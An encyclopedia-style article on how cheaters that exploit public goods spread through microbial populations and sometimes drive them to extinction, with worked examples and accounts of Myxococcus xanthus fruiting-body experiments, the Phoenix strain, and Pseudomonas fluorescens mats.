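# Cheater takeover and population collapse in experimental evolution

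## How a cheater can spread and ruin the population it lives in

Cheater takeover occurs when individuals that use a shared benefit without helping to produce it spread through a population that lives on that benefit. In some laboratory populations of bacteria and yeast, cheaters spread until the benefit fails, and then the whole population crashes, cheaters included. Microbes are well suited to studying this process because they divide so quickly that a month of culturing can cover more than a hundred generations. Experimenters can also control population size and conditions and preserve specimens from every stage, as Allen and Nowak (2013) point out in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*.

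The shared benefit is usually a public good, meaning something that takes one individual energy and material to make but that others can also use. For example, many bacteria secrete enzymes that cut proteins in the surrounding liquid into pieces small enough to absorb, and much of this digested food drifts off to other cells. An individual that makes the public good is called a cooperator. A cheater (some papers write "cheat" or "defector") makes little or none of it and does better than cooperators when mixed with them. These terms don't imply intention, since a laboratory cheater is often a cell with one broken gene.

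To test whether a strain cheats, researchers grow it alone and mixed with producers. According to West and Griffin (2024) in *Microbial Primer*, non-producers that cheat grow worse than producers when the two are grown separately, but better when they are mixed. Both results matter, since a strain that outgrew the producers in both settings would simply be a better grower. An obligate cheater cannot grow or survive the test conditions at all without cooperators. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, found one in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A mutant that makes no protein-cutting enzymes barely grew by itself on gelatin, a protein. When it started as 1% of a mixture with the normal strain, it made up 4.3% of the cells after 36 hours.

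Lynn and colleagues put the mutant's relative fitness in that mixture at 1.4. Relative fitness measures how fast one type multiplies compared with another in the same culture, and 1.4 means that the cheaters doubled seven times while the cooperators doubled five times. The ratio can be 1.4 whether the culture ends up thick with cells or nearly clear. If such an advantage lasts, the cheaters may become the large majority, which is a takeover. Fixation means that one type reaches 100%, and a population can die after a takeover without reaching fixation.

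### A rising share of a falling total

Natural selection acts on differences between types that live together. In a well-mixed culture, a cheater that lowers the supply of digested food lowers it equally for itself and for cooperators, so the loss doesn't favor either type. But only cooperators use resources to digest the food, which slows their growth relative to the cheaters'. The cheaters' share therefore rises, regardless of what happens to the total population.

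A small calculation shows how late the damage can appear. Suppose a culture starts at one-twentieth of the maximum size its food allows. In each cycle it can multiply by 100 times the cooperators' share, up to that maximum, and the experimenter then dilutes it 20-fold into fresh medium. To hold its size, the culture must be able to multiply at least 20-fold per cycle, so cooperators must make up at least 20% of it. A culture of pure cooperators could multiply 100-fold, far more than it needs. Cheaters start at 1% of the culture, and the ratio of cheaters to cooperators rises 1.5-fold in each cycle. For simplicity, the cooperators' share after each rise determines growth in that same cycle.

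| Cycle | Cheaters' share | Possible growth | Final density (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 99-fold | 100 |
| 5 | 7% | 93-fold | 100 |
| 10 | 37% | 63-fold | 100 |
| 14 | 75% | 25-fold | 100 |
| 15 | 82% | 18-fold | 92 |
| 16 | 87% | 13-fold | 60 |
| 17 | 91% | 9-fold | 28 |
| 18 | 94% | 6-fold | 9 |
| 20 | 97% | 3-fold | 0.3 |

For 14 cycles the culture looks healthy because it still fills the flask each time. The cooperators had capacity to spare, so losing some of it doesn't lower the final population at first. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators after *n* cycles is 1.5ⁿ/99. It passes 4 to 1, the point where cooperators fall below 20%, between the 14th and 15th cycles. From there the decline reinforces itself. If the flask holds at most a billion cells, about 20 are left at the end of cycle 24 and none after cycle 25.

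The number of cheaters peaks in cycle 15. Over the next two cycles it falls by two-thirds, even though their share of the population rises from 82% to 91%. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators still grows 1.5-fold per cycle, exactly as it did at the start, so the cheaters' relative advantage gives no sign that the culture is dying.

Diluting the culture only 5-fold delays its decline by just four cycles, to the 19th, even though the population can then hold its size with 5% cooperators. Starting with one cheater in a million postpones the decline to the 38th cycle.

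Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, saw decades ago that selection need not raise the average fitness of a population. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, set out the reasoning for two competing types. Fitness here is absolute: the rate at which a type actually multiplies. The rate of change of average fitness is then a sum:

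change in average fitness = *V* + *E*

*V* is the genetic variance in fitness, which is never negative, because types that multiply faster replace slower ones. *E* is the average change in each type's fitness as the mix around it changes. With cheaters, *E* is negative because every cooperator lost means less food for all. Average fitness falls whenever this loss is larger than *V*. If the worked example is run as continuous growth below its ceiling, *V* is about one-sixth of the loss when half the cells are cheaters.

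Two simplifications make the outcome in this example worse than in many real cultures. First, the example holds the cheaters' advantage constant, whereas West and Griffin note that cheaters often do best when they are rare and have many cooperators to exploit. If the advantage disappears while cooperators are still above the share that the culture needs, the two types coexist and neither goes extinct. Second, the example assumes thorough mixing. Bacteria outside a shaken flask tend to grow next to their own clones, so much of a cooperator's product goes to other cooperators.

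Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection within a population drives it to extinction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists "Darwinian extinction" and "self-extinction" among other names for it. A declining population can escape extinction through evolutionary rescue, in which a better adapted genotype spreads in time. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, describe a race between adaptation and extinction in which the rescuing type must have a positive growth rate under conditions where its ancestor declines. Outcompeting the ancestor is not enough, since cheaters outcompete cooperators even as the population collapses. Rescue also becomes harder as the population shrinks, because it produces fewer new mutants.

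### Losing yield, losing the good, losing the population

This kind of ruin is usually named after *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which Hardin (1968) imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes, so each keeps adding more. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The parallel with microbes is close but imperfect, because grass exists before the herds arrive and may grow back when they leave, whereas a secreted enzyme exists only as long as some cell makes it.

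*The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) sorts the biological cases by how far the damage goes. In a "component" tragedy, selfish competition lowers the group's performance without causing collapse. In a collapsing tragedy, the competition continues until the resource is gone, which can destroy the population too if the resource was essential. Bees provide examples of both. In *Melipona* colonies, more larvae become queens than is good for the colony, but enough become workers for it to survive. In Cape honey bee colonies, so many workers can start reproducing instead of working that the colony collapses.

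Whether the resource is essential matters because a population can survive the complete loss of a public good. West and Griffin describe how *P. aeruginosa* strains in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis stop making siderophores, secreted molecules that capture iron, over time, apparently because cheats outcompete the producers. The bacteria then rely more on another way of getting iron, which seems less efficient but benefits only the cell that uses it. Lynn and colleagues therefore reserve the term "collapsing tragedy" for the extinction of the entire population, which is the more useful sense for studying whether cheating kills.

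Many reported "collapses" fall well short of extinction. *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* describes mutants that make no surfactin, a secreted substance that the bacteria need in order to swarm over a surface. The mutants spread through repeated reinoculations until this group behaviour collapsed and the population could no longer swarm. In *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cheaters reached a high share in two of four bacterial lines kept on milk protein for 30 days, and those cultures yielded fewer cells. This is a tragedy of the commons, but a drop in yield is much less severe than extinction.

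### Why most experiments could not show an extinction

Bacteria are usually grown in batch culture, in a flask of medium left for a day or two. Density climbs until the food runs out and then levels off. As Lynn and colleagues explain, cheaters can invade such a culture and perhaps stop its growth, but they cannot eliminate it, because nothing removes the existing cells. Experimenters therefore tended to measure relative fitness and infer the tragedy from it. In the worked example, cheaters have the advantage both in cycle 2, when the flask is full, and in cycle 20, when it is nearly empty. Their relative fitness, counted in doublings, rises from about 1.1 to about 1.6 while the culture is dying. Collapse was also easy to miss in theory, because much of it, as Allen and Nowak observe, assumed for simplicity that population size stays roughly constant while the types compete.

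An experiment can show extinction only if cells are steadily lost and the survivors have to replace them. Serial transfer removes cells in steps. The experimenter grows a culture, moves a small diluted part of it to fresh medium, and repeats, as in the worked example. The transferred drop contains enzyme as well as cells, so each new culture begins with some public good that it did not have to make. In *P. aeruginosa*, this head start can decide the outcome. *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that when researchers washed the enzyme off the cells before each transfer, growth collapsed after seven rounds. A population that survives serial transfer may therefore do so partly because of enzyme carried over from the previous culture.

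In a chemostat, fresh medium flows constantly into a stirred vessel and culture flows out at the same rate, so cells are lost continuously. If a tenth of the volume passes through every hour, the cells must double about every seven hours to maintain their numbers, and a type that grows more slowly washes out. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in a model of this system, obligate cheaters drive both themselves and the cooperators toward zero, however few cheaters there are at the start. Let *F* be the growth rate that the digested food allows and *D* the rate of outflow. Cheaters put everything they absorb into growth, so their numbers change at a per-capita rate of *F* − *D*. Cooperators put only a fraction *q* into growth and use the rest to make the enzyme that digests the food, so their rate is *qF* − *D*. Outflow removes both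 types equally, but cheaters grow faster, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls for as long as there is any growth. Eventually too few cooperators remain to digest the food, *F* drops below *D*, and both types decline.

Outflow that is too fast will wash out even a culture of pure cooperators. A convincing experiment therefore needs a control culture of cooperators alone that persists under the same conditions in which the mixed culture dies.

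Lynn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that very few experiments had directly demonstrated a population collapse as the end result of cheating. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, evolutionary suicide appears in a wide range of ecological models but has received little attention from empirical researchers. Method is part of the reason, but Rankin and colleagues also point out that a collapsing tragedy tends to destroy the thing under study, and that species alive today probably have good defences against their most common cheaters, since populations without such defences have already died out. Researchers have therefore had to produce collapses in the laboratory. The rare earlier examples that Lynn and colleagues cite come from two bacteria that build structures together: *Myxococcus xanthus*, which gathers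 into spore-bearing bodies when it starves, and *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which forms floating mats.

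## Myxococcus: cheaters that wiped out their populations, and one that regained cooperation

*Myxococcus xanthus* lives in soil and feeds on fungi and other bacteria. While food lasts, its rod-shaped cells grow and divide. When food runs out, tens of thousands of them gather and build a fruiting body, a mound in which some cells turn into round, dormant spores that can survive long periods without food. Only a small minority of the cells become spores, and the others die or remain rods (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*). Gregory Velicer, who has led much of the research on this species, suggested in Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* that the dead cells may feed those that are turning into spores. If all the cells in the mound are clones, a cell that dies this way still helps copies of its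 own genes to survive.

The cells coordinate this work with several chemical signals, which serve as the public good. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (Schaal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two genes, *asgB* and *csgA*, that the cells need to produce two of the signals. When a mutation breaks either gene, a group made up only of mutants produces fewer spores by several orders of magnitude. Among normal cells, however, the mutant receives the signals it can't make and can develop. The signal that depends on *csgA* travels only a short distance, and *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports that mutants can cheat on it only if the starting mixture contains enough normal cells.

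A mutant can therefore do very badly alone and very well in company. Suppose that 100 million cells starve together and 1% of them are mutants. If one cooperator in a hundred becomes a spore, the cooperators make 990,000 spores. If one mutant in ten does so, the mutants make 100,000, or 9% of the total. Starved by itself, the same mutant might make ten spores from 100 million cells, because nothing supplies the missing signal. Researchers put the comparison on a logarithmic scale:

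*W* = log₁₀(fraction of mutants that become spores ÷ fraction of cooperators that become spores)

Here *W* is 1 because the mutants' fraction is ten times the cooperators'. A mutant is cheating if it makes few spores alone but has a positive *W* in the mixture.

The first known cheaters of this kind came from a 1990s experiment in which Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski kept 12 populations of *M. xanthus* in nutrient-rich liquid for 1,000 generations. The cells never starved, so mutations that damaged fruiting-body development did them no harm, and the populations lost social abilities in various ways. The researchers then starved some of the evolved clones together with their cooperative ancestor. Clones from several of the populations made up a larger share of the spores than of the starting mixture, as did two mutants with known defects in developmental genes. The evolved clones had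 had no starving cooperators to exploit during the 1,000 generations, so their ability to cheat was a by-product of growing in nutrient-rich liquid.

### Five rounds of starvation

In 2001 and 2002, Fiegna and Velicer tested how cheaters affect a population over several famines, which a cheater's success in a single famine doesn't show. They published the results in 2003. They mixed each of three genetically different cheaters with the same cooperator, at 1% cheaters to 99% cooperators. *MyxoEE-2*, the project's own account of the experiment, describes five cycles. In each one, the bacteria grew in rich broth and then starved for five days on agar. The next cycle began when the spores germinated. Fiegna and Velicer counted both types after every starvation phase and every growth phase.

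They needed both counts because growth hides losses. If 50 spores survive a famine and then double about 23 times, they reach half a billion cells, and a count made only after growth would look normal. Growth in broth also doesn't depend on the signals, so even a population made up entirely of cheaters can grow to high density. In *M. xanthus* the damage comes all at once, when the food runs out, whereas the food supply of the enzyme producers in the worked example above shrank a little with each cycle.

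The mixtures had four different outcomes. In some, the cheaters persisted and the total population barely declined. In others, the cheaters persisted after the population crashed. In others still, the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived. In the rest, both cheaters and cooperators died out, which is the only outcome that strictly counts as a collapsing tragedy.

How often each fate occurred is less clear. Live Science reported that most of the mixed populations died out entirely, but the article is unreliable on details, since it describes a whole fruiting body of 100,000 cells as a spore. *MyxoEE-2* gives more prominence to coexistence and to crashes that only the cooperators survived. Total extinctions certainly occurred, as both papers by Schaal and her colleagues refer to them as established results.

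The cheater's genotype can explain why the mixtures had different fates, since they all started with the same share of cheaters. If *W* stays at 1 and growth doesn't change the proportions, a cheater that starts at 1% reaches 9% after one famine, 50% after two and 91% after three. If *W* is 0.1, it reaches only 3% after all five famines. A weak cheater would therefore look harmless throughout the experiment, even if it would have done harm in a longer one.

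Studies of strong cheaters from the 1,000-generation populations showed that some lose their advantage when they become too common. Above a certain frequency, they turn a smaller fraction of their cells into spores than the cooperators do. According to *MyxoEE-2*, this reversal is why some cheaters and cooperators can coexist for long periods.

But because famines come one at a time, a strong cheater may overshoot the threshold instead of settling at it. If the threshold is 80%, the cheater with a *W* of 1 enters its third famine at 50%, well below the threshold, and comes out at 91%. It then grows to full density and enters the fourth famine with far too few cooperators. The outcome depends on how badly spore formation fails. The table below assumes that half a billion cells starve, that 91% of them are cheaters, and that a cooperator is now 100 times as likely as a cheater to become a spore.

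| Cooperators that become spores | Expected cooperator spores | Expected cheater spores | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 45 | 4.5 | Both types survive (99%) |
| 1 in 10 million | 4.5 | 0.45 | Only cooperators survive (63%) |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.45 | 0.05 | Nobody survives (61%) |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one mechanism can lead to three of the four fates. When fewer than ten cells survive, the result depends largely on chance. In the middle row, both types would still survive in about a third of cases, so identical mixtures could end differently. The cheaters are more likely to disappear, even though they make up nine-tenths of the starving cells, because they depend on signals that very few cells still make. If they do disappear, the remaining cooperators can regrow without them.

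The cheater's starting share would matter too. A cheater that starts at 3% of the population rather than 1% rises to 24%, then 76%, then 97%. The cooperators then enter the fatal famine at 3% instead of 9%, which could turn a crash into an extinction. A higher starting share doesn't always make the crash worse, however, because the severity depends on how far the last jump carries the cheaters past the threshold.

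### Phoenix

In one of the mixtures, the population had nearly collapsed when a new strain unexpectedly appeared and took over. The researchers named it Phoenix, usually shortened to PX, and Fiegna, Yu, Kadam and Velicer described it in 2006. Phoenix descended from the obligate cheater in the mixture, not from the cooperator, but it cooperated well and could build fruiting bodies and make spores without help.

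Live Science reported that Phoenix produced more surviving cells than either strain in the original mixture, and *MyxoEE-2* reported that it displaced the original cooperator. The cheater from which Phoenix evolved could still exploit the original cooperator, but it could not exploit Phoenix.

Without that immunity, the recovery might not have lasted. If Phoenix had only regained spore production, it would have been surrounded by the cheaters it evolved from, and they could have taken over again. Phoenix could survive a famine that its parent could not survive alone, as evolutionary rescue requires, and it could also outcompete the other types present.

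The cheater could hardly make spores by itself, so its lineage survived the earlier famines, and lasted until the mutation occurred, only because the original cooperators supplied the signals. The takeover probably also improved the odds, because as cheaters became a larger share of the population, more of its new mutations arose in them. Velicer told Live Science, "A defective social strategy need not be an evolutionary dead end."

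To find out what had changed, Velicer, Raddatz and colleagues (2006), in *Comprehensive mutation identification in an evolved bacterial cooperator and its cheating ancestor*, sequenced Phoenix's 9.14-million-base genome. They read it about 19 times on average with a new, faster method, the first use of such sequencing in evolutionary biology. They then checked about 45% of the genome with the older technique and found nothing that the new one had missed. Phoenix differed from the lineage's laboratory ancestor at 15 single bases, and the team found no duplicated stretches, longer deletions or pieces that had moved.

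Fourteen of the 15 mutations arose in the first phase of evolution, when the cooperative ancestor became a cheater. The remaining mutation was new in Phoenix and restored development.

The mutation count also shows that Phoenix regained cooperation through a new mutation, not by reversing an old one. Reversing one of the cheater's 14 mutations would have left 13 differences from the ancestor, but Phoenix had 15. It kept all 14, including whatever had broken its development, and gained another that made up for the damage. Biologists call this compensation, and it helps to explain why Phoenix cooperated again but behaved differently from the original cooperator when it met the cheater.

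The new mutation led the researchers to a previously unknown small RNA, which they named Pxr. Small RNAs regulate genes, often by binding to the messenger RNA that carries a gene's instructions and changing how much protein the cell makes from it. *A conserved stem of the Myxococcus xanthus sRNA Pxr controls sRNA accumulation* reports that in normal cells, Pxr blocks the development of fruiting bodies while food is plentiful. When starvation begins, the level of its active form drops quickly and development can begin. When researchers deleted the gene for Pxr from the normal laboratory strain, the bacteria built fruiting bodies and made many spores even when food was plentiful.

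Pxr thus blocks development, and the most likely explanation of Phoenix's history is that the cheater could no longer lift this block when it starved. One of the 14 earlier mutations could have caused that by damaging the pathway that signals starvation to Pxr. In that case, a mutation that disabled Pxr would allow development to proceed without repairing the pathway. This also makes it less surprising that one mutation could restore something as elaborate as a fruiting body, because the cheater could still build one once development was no longer blocked.

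A cheater that had lost the gene for a signal altogether might not have recovered so easily, because removing an inhibitor would not restore the missing product. The three cheaters in the experiment were genetically different, and there is no reason to think that a single mutation could have restored cooperation in each of them.

We can't estimate from Phoenix how often cheaters recover, because it is a single event in an experiment that Fiegna and Velicer hadn't designed to catch new mutations. If such events occur at random, seeing one is compatible (at the 95% level) with a true average of anything from 0.03 to 5.6 per run of the experiment, a 200-fold range. The figure would also depend on the cheater's particular defect, on how many cells were dividing, and on whether a rescue mutation came before the last spores had gone. Yu, Kleiner and Velicer later reported other spontaneous recoveries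 of the lost trait, in a 2016 paper that *MyxoEE-2* lists, and used them to find genes that regulate Pxr. So this lineage seems to have more than one way to recover, but those mutants don't show how often one would appear in time to save a dying population.

### When cheating fails

Fiegna and Velicer grew their bacteria in rich broth before each round of starvation, as most laboratories do. Growing them this way favors cheaters. For their 2024 paper, Schaal, Manhes and Velicer grew two cheater strains from the 1,000-generation populations and a normal cooperator separately for four days, either in standard broth or in broth with a tenth of the usual nutrient. They then mixed one part cheaters with nine parts cooperators, in every combination of prior broths, and starved the mixtures for five days. They heated the mixtures at 50 °C for two hours to kill any cells that had not become spores,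 and counted the surviving spores.

Each cheater cheated strongly when it and the cooperator had both been well fed. When the cooperator had been grown on poor broth, the first cheater had no detectable advantage, whatever its own diet had been. The second lost its advantage only if it and the cooperator had both been underfed. Past diet had no detectable effect on how many spores any strain produced alone, so underfeeding had changed how the strains interacted rather than simply making the cheaters worse at forming spores. Schaal and colleagues suggest that underfed cooperators may send out less signal, that underfed cheaters may respond to it less or develop more slowly, or that the number of dying cells may shift, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also ran each combination only four times, so they may have missed small advantages.

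Diet had a similar effect on some wild strains that all cooperated well. When both had been well fed, a strain from California exploited one from India, meaning that it turned more of its cells into spores when the two were mixed than it did alone. When either had been underfed, there was no longer clear evidence of exploitation.

In soil, *M. xanthus* probably often goes hungry before it starves completely. Schaal and colleagues infer that cheating may be less common under some natural conditions than laboratory tests suggest. The same caution should apply to the crashes that cheaters caused in the five-cycle experiment, where populations went straight from abundant food to starvation. Scarcity does not protect cooperators in every species, however. In an earlier experiment with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, more nutrients made cheaters less successful. Those bacteria cooperated while they fed,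 whereas *M. xanthus* builds its fruiting bodies after the food has run out.

Whether a mutant can cheat also depends on the strain it is mixed with. In their 2022 paper, Schaal, Yu, Vasse and Velicer tested a *csgA* mutant that cheats on the common laboratory strain. They mixed it at 1% with each of 23 wild strains from around the world and starved the mixtures. The mutant failed to cheat on any of the wild strains, and in every mixture it made extremely few spores or none that the team could detect.

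The wild cooperators suppressed the cheating mutant because it was a foreign strain, not because it cheated. When the researchers repeated the mixtures with a fully cooperative relative of the mutant, it also left no detectable spores. Wild strains of *M. xanthus* are often hostile to one another, and a strain in the minority nearly always loses.

The team also tested the mutant against nine much closer relatives, where hostility can't explain the results. These clones had descended from the laboratory strain in another evolution experiment. None had gained more than 20 mutations, and their recent ancestors had neither starved nor met a cheater. The mutant still did worse against eight of the nine than against the original strain. Two clones, each only ten mutations from that strain, appeared to beat it outright. The mutant's average *W* was −0.7 against one and −2.1 against the other, which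 means that the fraction of its cells that became spores was about a fifth of the first clone's and less than a hundredth of the second's. Schaal and colleagues conclude that cooperators can become resistant to a cheater by accident, while adapting to something else. Phoenix, which evolved from the cheater itself, became resistant in one step.

Whether a mutation produces a cheater can also depend on the strain's genetic background. When the team disrupted *csgA* in the same way in four wild strains and the laboratory strain, the wild strains each lost at least about 99% of their spore production, while the laboratory strain had no measurable loss.

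So a cheater that can ruin the population in which it arose may be harmless a few centimetres away, where the cells are different. Wild *M. xanthus* is genetically diverse even over short distances, which should keep most cheaters from spreading far. This diversity protects the species better than any single population, because a cheater always starts out among its own close relatives. Cooperators can also evolve active defenses. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes work by Manhes and Velicer in which a cooperative lineage that *csgA* mutants repeatedly exploited in the laboratory evolved to police them.

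All these tests put existing cheaters with cooperators. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) instead let cheaters arise on their own, to see how the outcome depends on the bottleneck, here the number of cells passed from one cycle to the next. Narrow bottlenecks often help cooperation because the few cells that get through tend to found groups of close relatives.

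The team ran eight populations, all from cooperative ancestors, for ten cycles. In each cycle the bacteria grew in broth and then starved on agar, and heat killed every cell that had not become a spore. The spores went onto a lawn of *Escherichia coli*, where they had to germinate and hunt. Four days later the researchers moved 1% of the population to new broth in four of the lines and 15% in the other four.

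After ten cycles, all the 1% populations built better fruiting bodies than the 15% populations did. Three clones from one of the 1% populations made on average about a thousand times as many spores as three clones from one of the 15% populations. The 1% clones had kept their ancestors' ability to make spores but hadn't improved on it, while the 15% clones had lost most of it. Further sampling showed that the 15% population was a mixture of good and poor spore makers. When the researchers starved a poor spore maker together with a good one, the poor one made about 25 times as many spores as expected from how it did by itself, and the good one made about one-fortieth as many.

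All three sequenced 15% clones carried the same mutation, which changes a single amino acid in a protein that regulates genes. When the team put this mutation into the ancestor, it cut spore production more than a millionfold but gave the altered strain an advantage when mixed with normal cells. A single mutation was therefore enough to turn a cooperator into a cheater, and Phoenix's return to cooperation also took only one. Undoing the cheater mutation in an evolved clone restored much of its spore production but didn't remove its competitive advantage, so other mutations must have contributed too.

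These cheaters did not destroy their population. Good and poor spore makers still coexisted after ten famines, which resembles the mildest outcome in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment. Part of the cheaters' success may not have come from cheating. The 15% clones were also better at hunting *E. coli*, and in the only one tested for germination, all the spores germinated within four hours, while none did in the 1% clone. Germination and hunting also rely on substances that the cells share, so narrow bottlenecks had preserved some forms of cooperation at the expense of others.

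The narrow bottleneck probably did not eliminate the cheaters by chance. Even a 1% transfer, the smallest the populations could survive, carried about 100,000 cells. A cheater that made up 1% of the population would have sent about 1,000 cells through, far too many to lose that way. The 1% lines also spent more of each cycle growing in broth than the lines in the other treatment, because they started from one-fifteenth as many cells and needed about four more doublings to reach the same density. That alone would favor fast growers, and the 1% clones did grow better than their ancestors.

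Kalathera and colleagues built a computer model of a simplified version of the life cycle, in which bottleneck size made no difference. Good spore makers won when making spores reduced fitness only slightly and germinating cells kept more of the benefit of their own secretions. Poor spore makers won when making spores reduced fitness substantially and the cells shared those secretions freely. The model reproduces both results if each treatment has its own fitness reduction and degree of sharing, but it doesn't explain why these would differ between the 1% and 15% transfers.

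## Pseudomonas fluorescens: surface mats that cheats cause to sink

*Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives in soil and on plants, grows best where it has oxygen. In a vial that isn't shaken to mix in air, the cells use up oxygen faster than it diffuses down from the surface, and the broth soon contains almost none. The surface then becomes the best place to grow, but the ancestral cells can't form a lasting layer there.

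Mutants that can form mats at the surface appear reliably within days. They are called wrinkly spreaders because their colonies on agar are wrinkled, while the ancestor's are smooth. Their mutations raise the level of cyclic-di-GMP, a signalling molecule inside the cell, which makes the cell overproduce cellulose, a glue. Daughter cells stay attached after they divide, so a growing clone spreads over the surface as a sheet one cell thick, sticks to the glass and then thickens into a mat. Spiers (2014) explains in *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* that the mat's cells can then grow faster than competitors in the airless broth below. The glue is the public good, since it holds up every cell in the mat.

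A new wrinkly spreader seems to need help from the smooth cells around it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *No lone winners* (2026), smooth cells briefly occupy the surface before any mat exists and change conditions there in ways that help the mutants establish themselves. Without these ancestral cells, the mutants typically fail. Yet researchers have often grown mats from wrinkly spreaders alone, probably because they can start a vial with a whole colony, whereas a new mutant is a single cell. Rodríguez Sánchez (2026), in *Bacterial collectives*, describes mat formation as density-dependent.

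### How cheaters sink a mat

In a study published in 2003, Paul and Katrina Rainey measured how much making glue slows growth. They mixed equal numbers of wrinkly spreaders and smooth cells and let them grow for 24 hours, while food and oxygen were still plentiful. The wrinkly spreaders had a relative fitness of 0.80, and by the end smooth cells outnumbered them more than tenfold. Wrinkly spreaders can still take over later, because forming a mat gives them the best access to oxygen.

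The Raineys then started cultures with wrinkly spreaders only. By day five, mutants had appeared that no longer stuck together and formed smooth colonies. These grew about as fast as the ancestor, with a relative fitness of 0.96 and a margin of error that included 1, so losing the glue had apparently restored all the growth that making it had taken away.

Smooth cells can also live in the broth, where they don't need a mat. To find out whether the mutants were cheaters, the Raineys therefore grew them with and without wrinkly spreaders. The mutants did better with wrinkly spreaders, at least in the first few days. Those inside the mat had access to oxygen without making any glue.

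Mutants below the mat fared much worse. Between days two and three, the mat thickened from a fine film into a solid layer, and the number of live cells in the broth fell from 6.5 billion per millilitre to about 0.1 billion. The Raineys got a similar drop by covering two-day-old cultures with 2 mm of oil, which suggests that the mat had suffocated the cells. They looked for a virus that might have killed the cells and found none. A cheater's advantage therefore depended on its position, because the mat gave only some cheaters access to oxygen and deprived the rest.

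By day three, cheaters made up 24% of the cells in the mats of mixed cultures. To measure how much this weakened the mats, the Raineys loaded them with glass beads until they collapsed. Mats with cheaters held 79 mg on average, about four-fifths less than the 432 mg held by mats of the same age made only of wrinkly spreaders. If strength were proportional to the share of sticky cells, the mixed mats would have held about 330 mg.

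A mat with no beads on it carries only its own weight, so it can lose much of its strength before any change is visible. The wrinkly spreaders in mixed cultures grew as well as those in pure cultures for four days, and then the mats collapsed abruptly. The enzyme producers in the worked example above also had spare capacity, but their culture thinned out over several cycles, whereas a mat that can no longer support itself sinks to the bottom, where its cells run out of oxygen.

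Mats made only of wrinkly spreaders also sink, because they aren't buoyant and become too heavy to stay up as they grow. Wrinkly spreaders declined gradually in the Raineys' pure cultures for this reason, so the cheaters hastened a collapse that would have happened anyway. Cheaters may also have caused some of the later decline in these cultures, since new ones had arisen by day five even though the Raineys had added none.

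A sunken mat doesn't re-form from its pieces, but smooth cells remain in the vial and the surface is open again. New wrinkly spreaders arise by mutation, build another mat and produce new cheaters. Smooth cells and wrinkly spreaders can alternate for a long time because each type does well when the other is common. The cheaters destroy the mat but not the population, so this is not a collapsing tragedy in the strict sense. Unlike the obligate cheaters of *Myxococcus*, they can live without cooperators, and their descendants can become cooperators again.

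### Cheaters as founders of the next mat

Because of that last ability, Rainey and Kerr suggested in *Cheats as first propagules* (2010) that cheats, "while being the nemesis of the mat, are also its potential savior." A mat cannot reproduce as a mat. Pieces that break off fall to the bottom and die (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Evolution of multicellularity*). But a smooth cell can swim away, and a descendant that mutates back to the sticky form can start a new mat elsewhere. Rainey and Kerr compared the mat to an animal's body and the smooth cells to its eggs and sperm.

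Katrin Hammerschmidt, Caroline Rose, Ben Kerr and Paul Rainey tested the idea in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) by making smooth cells a necessary part of a two-phase cycle. Each cycle began with a single wrinkly colony in a small vial of broth, which was left still for six days. If the mat was intact at the end, the researchers mixed the vial, spread a tiny sample on agar and looked for smooth colonies. They pooled all the smooth colonies and used them to start a second vial. Three days later, they spread a sample from that vial and picked one colony of the most common wrinkly type to start the next generation.

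A line could therefore die out if its mat collapsed before day six, if the mat produced too few smooth cells to show up in the sample, or if the smooth cells failed to produce wrinkly spreaders. Initially, every change between the forms required a new mutation. In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because they had too few smooth cells, the cheaters, on day six.

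For the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 groups of eight and replaced each line that died with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from the same group. They ran a second set of 120 lines under the same rules, except that they picked wrinkly colonies after the first phase and discarded the smooth ones. After both sets had gone through ten generations, the team compared the evolved lines with newly arisen wrinkly spreaders that had not been through the experiment.

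| | Smooth cells passed on | Smooth cells discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Success at leaving new mats | Rose | Rose |
| Number of cells in a mat | Fell | Rose |
| Production of smooth cells | Earlier and more reliable | Later and in fewer lines |

When the team discarded the smooth cells, the lines improved because their cells grew better, and they may also have begun to suppress cheating. When the smooth cells founded the next stage, the lines left more new mats even though each mat contained fewer cells. The smooth cells didn't grow faster than before, so the likely explanation is a higher rate of switching between the two forms. Chance alone would produce a gain in new mats that large about 4% of the time and a loss of cells that large about 0.3% of the time, so the evidence for the gain was weaker.

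Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014) concluded that the fitness of the groups had become "decoupled" from the fitness of their cells. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) showed why this comparison of group and cell fitness fails. Three of the four scientists behind the original experiment co-wrote it. The 2014 paper measured cell fitness inside a mat over six days but group fitness over a full cycle. When both are counted over the same period and the same events, cells and groups must grow at the same long-term rate, provided that the mix of group sizes has stabilized.

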